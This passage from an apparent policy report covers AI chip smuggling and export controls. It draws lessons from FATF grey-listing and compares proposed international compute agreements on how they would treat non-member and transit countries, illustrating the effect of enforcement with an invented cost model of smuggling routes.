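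Experts from other countries review each country's laws and how well they work. A country with a poor result normally has a year to improve. If it does not, its government agrees an action plan with the FATF, which puts the country on its "grey list" of places under increased monitoring. To leave the list, the country must complete its plan and pass an inspection. Until then, foreign banks may charge customers there more, ask them more questions or stop dealing with them. The FATF also keeps a "black list" of a few countries, including North Korea and Iran, against which it asks governments to take stronger measures.

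Governments have changed their laws to avoid this. In October 2012 the FATF warned Turkey that it would suspend the country's membership the following February unless Turkey passed an adequate law against terrorist financing. The Turkish parliament passed one about two weeks before the deadline. Thailand, which the FATF had publicly criticised in February 2012, brought a similar law into force a year later and left the list that June. Julia Morse, a political scientist, argues in *The Bankers' Blacklist* (2022) that listing makes countries more likely to pass such laws, mainly because of pressure from banks and investors.

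Studies disagree about how much grey-listing reduces the flow of money into a country. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper that it cuts capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. Matthew Collin and colleagues found in 2016 that listed countries received up to 10 per cent fewer cross-border payments, but sent no fewer. Other economists found no clear average effect on international bank flows. Countries are listed partly because their institutions are weak, which also deters investors, so it is hard to tell how much of any loss the listing caused.

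The main criticism is that governments pass the laws but do little to enforce them. The FATF's 2022 review found that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36 per cent in 2012, but that many still struggled to put them into practice. Turkey returned to the grey list in October 2021, eight years after passing its law, largely because of weak supervision and enforcement, and stayed there until June 2024.

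International pressure seems to change behaviour in some places. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as would-be customers and sent more than 7,400 emails to firms that set up companies. Nearly half of the replies did not ask for proper identification. Firms in tax havens, which had faced years of international pressure, followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries.

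The FATF was also of little use against trade with Russia. Turkey and the United Arab Emirates were on the grey list in 2022 and 2023, and could leave it without adopting Western sanctions, which are not part of the FATF's standards. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023 but did not blacklist the country, despite repeated requests from Ukraine. The FATF decides by consensus, and some of its members have close ties with Russia.

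### What carries over to chips

Closing a transit route should be more effective against AI chips than it was against most goods bound for Russia. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) estimates how much lost trade a country can replace elsewhere. Russia's seaborne crude exports to the countries behind the oil sanctions fell by about 91 per cent in a year, but other buyers bought enough to keep the total almost unchanged. For machinery and specialised parts, the paper assumes that 50 to 80 per cent of the lost trade is not replaced, although it did not estimate that range directly. AI chips probably belong in this group for now, because China cannot buy anything like Nvidia's chips from Turkey or India.

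Higher prices would also reduce the number of servers a buyer could get. The servers in English's order were priced at about $227,000 each, so $100 million would buy 440 of them. If smugglers added the same 70 per cent markup that Kyrgyz and other traders apparently did, it would buy only about 260. The higher price would hurt a university more than a large internet company.

Smugglers can probably open new chip routes as quickly as traders opened the Eurasian ones. The US chip rule of November 2026 singles out five countries, and C4ADS had already traced shipments through India and Vietnam. The United States can add a country without the agreement of 26 other governments, so it should be able to react faster than the EU did over Kyrgyzstan. Its threat to penalise governments that tolerate evasion will be harder to carry out against a large trading partner, as the EU's difficulty with China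 suggests.

A list of priority customs codes would help much less, because AI servers have no code of their own. Governments would need to create one, or set a performance threshold like the one in Malaysia's directive, before they could look for the kind of gaps that Chupilkin and colleagues found. Gaps were small at borders where officers record goods leaving Russia, which suggests a cheap measure for transit countries: matching each server's arrival with its installation or departure.

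The most useful lesson may be to put pressure on banks. A purchase on the scale of the alleged $2.5 billion Supermicro scheme almost certainly passes through large banks that need dollars. American export rules already forbid anyone to finance a chip deal that they know breaks the rules, but Executive Order 14114, which targeted trade with Russia, put banks at risk even when they did not know. A similar order for chips would make a bank in Bangkok or Kuala Lumpur ask where the servers were going, even if local law did not require it. It would work less well for small deals through regional Chinese banks, and it would probably delay payments for lawful data centres, as the Russia order delayed payments for oil.

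Fraud law does not cover a buyer who purchases servers honestly and later decides to divert them. A no-re-export clause would give the supplier a claim against that buyer. But a supplier that has already received its money may not bother to sue, and a shell company may have no money left to pay damages.

The FATF, like Resolution 1540, has the support of both China and the United States, which chip controls lack. Both countries are FATF members and want money laundering to be a crime. The FATF's list of serious crimes that a country's money-laundering law should cover includes fraud and smuggling but not breaches of another country's export controls. A transit country could therefore get excellent marks in its FATF review and still have no offence to charge when a trader openly ships H100s to China.

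## How proposed compute agreements would treat countries that do not join

Neither the UN Security Council nor the FATF requires countries to control AI chips, but researchers have proposed international agreements that would. No government has adopted one. Because the proposals have different aims, it would matter more under some than others if a country stays out.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes further and drafts a full treaty. It comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every mental task. *Toward a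 Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button", with a global body setting the rules and national agencies issuing licences. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes no treaty on chips, but recommends that sellers get a licence and that officials track where chips go.

| Proposal | Supply to outsiders | Reward | Checks | Penalties |
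|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield | No large quantities of the newest chips | Members may import them | An international agency monitors members | No imports until the country complies |
| Scher and colleagues | Presumption of refusal | Members get chips for permitted uses | Inspectors in member countries, intelligence agencies elsewhere | Sanctions, then sabotage or force |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Licences and quotas that depend on the buyer | Money and technical help for weak regulators | Audits of chip factories and large buyers | Trade sanctions and loss of supplies |
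| Hendrycks and colleagues | A licence naming the recipient | Easier licensing for reliable companies | Visits and cameras | Fines, criminal charges, no future shipments |

Some technical studies do not address countries that stay outside an agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how the United States and China could check on each other, but leaves out enforcement and the sharing of benefits. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) covers only technical feasibility, not legal obstacles or disputes over sovereignty. Those obstacles have caused much of the trouble in Singapore and Malaysia.

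### Refusing chips and rewarding members

Under Belfield's plan, an international agency would set safety rules for the largest AI training runs and check that each country enforced them. Members could not export large quantities of the newest chips to a country until the agency found it compliant. Belfield also expects members to refuse to supply "compute havens", countries that attract AI developers with lax rules, because the havens would undercut members' own companies.

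To import H100s, Thailand would have to track its chips and stop exports to countries that did not comply. It would probably need an export law that covers AI chips whatever their use, so the government would not have to prove a link to weapons.

Under the stricter treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, members would by default refuse any sale of AI chips or chipmaking equipment to a non-member. Even ordinary processors made with fairly modern methods would need authorisation. Members would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared facility and give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, even within their own country. These rules would cover buyers who purchase chips honestly and later decide to resell them, whom fraud law usually cannot reach.

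China would be a founding member, so sales of H100s to Shanghai would have a presumption of approval. Most of the shipments in the American court cases would no longer count as diversion if the parties reported them. Diversion would instead mean sending chips to non-members or to undeclared sites.

Taiwan cannot join the Chemical Weapons Convention, and it could not easily sign the proposed treaty either. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangement, under which it accepts inspections through an agreement with the United States and the IAEA without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

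The draft would still let a company in a non-member country rent remote access to chips inside a member country, because inspectors would monitor how customers used them. Scher and colleagues note that members could ban such rentals, or even the use of AI models over the internet. Al Ramiah and colleagues would instead make cloud companies verify the identity and purpose of large customers.

### Watching and penalising non-members

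A treaty cannot bind a country that has not accepted it. Under the draft, a member would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, but a non-member could refuse. The draft therefore relies on members' intelligence agencies, and encourages but does not require members to help them. Scher and colleagues think agencies could probably find data centres with 10,000 H100e, are unsure about 1,000, and expect sites below 100 to be quite difficult to find.

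If members had credible evidence that any country was trying to build superintelligence, they would normally start with trade sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or attack its data centres. Other members would promise not to retaliate, but that promise would not bind the country under attack. Scher and colleagues cite the right of self-defence, though lawyers disagree about whether it allows force before an attack is imminent. The clause also fits transit countries poorly, because a country that lets servers through is not building superintelligence itself.

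Hendrycks and colleagues expect rival powers to sabotage each other's most threatening AI projects even without a treaty. The chip controls they propose are aimed mainly at terrorists and small pariah states. They also give the example of a facility in Singapore that buys chips under a valid licence and reroutes them to China. Prosecuting the facility there would require a Singaporean law against the rerouting, but banning future shipments to it would not. Al Ramiah and colleagues likewise suggest cutting violators off from chip firmware, design software and manufacturing tools when no single authority has jurisdiction.

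### The cheapest route

A simple model shows why this difference matters. A smuggler compares routes by their expected cost per server:

c + p × L

Let c be the handling cost, p the chance of getting caught and L the loss if caught. Suppose a dealer buys a server for $150,000 and a customer in China will pay $300,000 for it, a resale premium of $150,000. If officers seize the server, the dealer loses the $300,000 sale. Route A goes through a country with no law on AI chips, and route B goes through a country that has one. All the numbers are invented.

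Route A: 5,000 + 5% × 300,000 = $20,000

Route B: 10,000 + 15% × 300,000 = $55,000

The dealer expects to make $130,000 using route A. If country A closes its route, the dealer switches to route B, which raises the cost by $35,000 and leaves an expected profit of $95,000. If the dealer still pays $150,000 for each server, closing A stops only deals with a premium between about $13,000 and $38,000. Country B would have to catch about 47 per cent of shipments to make route B unprofitable through seizures alone.

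Larger losses change the result. Suppose the dealer ships ten servers at a time and would pay $10 million to avoid prison. That adds $1 million per server to L. Or suppose a cloud company diverts 100 servers and would lose $100 million in future profit if Nvidia stopped supplying it, which also comes to $1 million per server. In this example, prison is a risk only in country B, but Nvidia can cut off a customer wherever the diversion happened.

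| What the smuggler risks | Cost on route A | Cost on route B | Best choice while A is open | Best choice once A closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The server only | $20,000 | $55,000 | Smuggle through A | Smuggle through B |
| The server, and prison in country B | $20,000 | $205,000 | Smuggle through A | Stop |
| The server, and future supply on either route | $70,000 | $205,000 | Smuggle through A | Stop |

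With these numbers, closing A and raising the penalty together stop the trade, but neither is enough alone. While A is open, a prison term in country B only moves the trade to A.

The effect of prison also depends on the size of the shipment. If the same dealer moves 100 servers at once, the $10 million adds only $100,000 per server, and route B costs $70,000. Smuggling becomes profitable again, although a large shipment is probably easier to catch. Losing future supply does not deter a shell company that planned to order only once.

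The model holds p, the chance of getting caught, fixed, but a small country that suddenly imports thousands of servers attracts attention. If that chance rose from 5 to about 17 per cent on route A, A would cost as much as route B and smugglers would use both.

### One uncovered country or a few chip makers

Scher and colleagues argue that a halt to dangerous AI development "must extend to all countries". They estimate that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years. They think superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, so one exception could defeat the agreement.

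The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs. That is about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach the limit. At the same rate per chip, 1,600 well-connected H100s would need about a week, and the roughly 7,000 chips in the Hao Global case would need less than two days. A cluster too small to train the most advanced models could therefore easily break this agreement.

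Smaller numbers of chips may also come to matter. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. If that continued, about 180 H100s could do two years from now what takes 1,600 today. This is one reason they want to restrict AI research as well as chips. Research restrictions would be even harder to enforce in a country outside the agreement.

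Belfield puts more weight on the small number of suppliers. Each item on the nuclear exporters' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company. Those companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so Belfield thinks an agreement needs only a small group of countries to participate actively. A first register of chip transfers could rely on reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Scher and Thiergart also point out that export controls reduce the number of governments that must cooperate, because they keep chips in fewer countries.

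The route model partly supports Belfield's position. Suppliers can raise the loss on every route at once, including routes through countries without laws. They can also refuse to sell to country A, and smugglers could then use A only for chips that had already leaked from somewhere else. A member that enforces its rules badly may therefore be a bigger problem than a non-member, because it can still buy chips. Most of the transit countries in the alleged smuggling cases could buy chips without an American licence at the time.

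The two positions differ most over chips that suppliers have already sold. Belfield considers stockpiling a minor problem because new generations quickly make old chips uncompetitive. That is a good answer if the aim is to stay ahead of a rival, but Scher and colleagues want to stop all training above a fixed size, and an old H100 counts as much towards that limit as it did when it was new. For them, the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, even if they are a tiny share of the world's total.

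Newer evidence on smuggling also weakens Belfield's position. In September 2024, Belfield cited assessments that diversion was relatively small, but Epoch AI's later median estimate is that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's computing power. Controlling the chip makers can probably slow a competitor, but it cannot enforce a ban on training in a country that already has a few thousand chips.

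### Chinese chips

Belfield assumed that the main suppliers were all American allies and thought China was "years if not decades" from making enough of its own advanced chips. In 2025, Scher and colleagues already described China's domestic supply chain as emerging. American officials thought Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips that year. Even 1 per cent of those would be 2,000 chips, more than the 1,600 H100s in the example above, though each Huawei chip was weaker than an H100.

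If China stayed outside the agreement, it could sell to any country that the members refused to supply, and their refusal might encourage those countries to buy from China. Sastry and colleagues list "decoupling" among the risks of controlling computing power, where countries cut off from a supplier build or buy their own alternatives. The members' threats would then be weaker. In the invented example, a cloud company that could replace half of its lost Nvidia supply with Chinese chips would risk losing $500,000 in future profit per server instead of $1 million. Route B would cost $130,000, and smuggling would be profitable again.

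Chinese chips would also weaken the incentive to smuggle, because a customer who can buy a good Huawei server will pay a smaller premium for a smuggled Nvidia server. If the premium fell to $30,000, so that a smuggled server sold for $180,000, route B would cost $37,000 and no longer be profitable, even when the dealer risked only the server. Route A would cost $14,000 and still be profitable. Better Chinese chips could therefore reduce the smuggling of Nvidia chips without limiting the total computing power in China.

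An agreement that included China would avoid much of this. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, inspectors would monitor Chinese chip factories as well as Taiwanese ones, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. But China would have to accept foreign inspectors just as it was gaining independence from foreign suppliers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge in their July 2026 version that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

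### Why countries might refuse to join

Belfield expects a compute agreement to draw the same complaint that critics make about the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five countries have nuclear weapons and forbids them to the rest. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which import many advanced chips, might resent losing access to them while they set up the required regulators. Belfield also thinks the international agency would more likely consist of American allies without China. Malaysia might then have to choose between its Chinese data-centre customers and its American chips, a choice it already fears under the American rule of November 2026.

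The draft by Scher and colleagues would spare Malaysia that choice but give it little influence. The United States and China would initially be the only members of the Executive Council, which would run the agreement. They could change the treaty for everybody, while other members could only make recommendations. A surprise inspection would need both countries' consent, so on the draft's wording either could block an inspection of its own sites.

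A medium-sized training run in Kuala Lumpur would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement by saying it reflects who leads in AI and allows quick decisions. They would let other powerful states join the Council, but that would probably not help Malaysia or Thailand.

In return, members could buy AI chips for permitted uses with a presumption of approval, whereas Malaysian companies now need an American licence. The Council's members would fund the regular budget. Al Ramiah and colleagues also suggest international money or technical support for countries that cannot afford their own inspectors, though they do not say how much.

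Under the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, a country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable all its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. It could still face sanctions or force afterwards if it pursued superintelligence. These terms are meant to stop a country from joining, buying chips and then leaving with them. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon three years later. If Malaysia joined, nearly all the chips in its data centres would come under a treaty that two other countries could rewrite.
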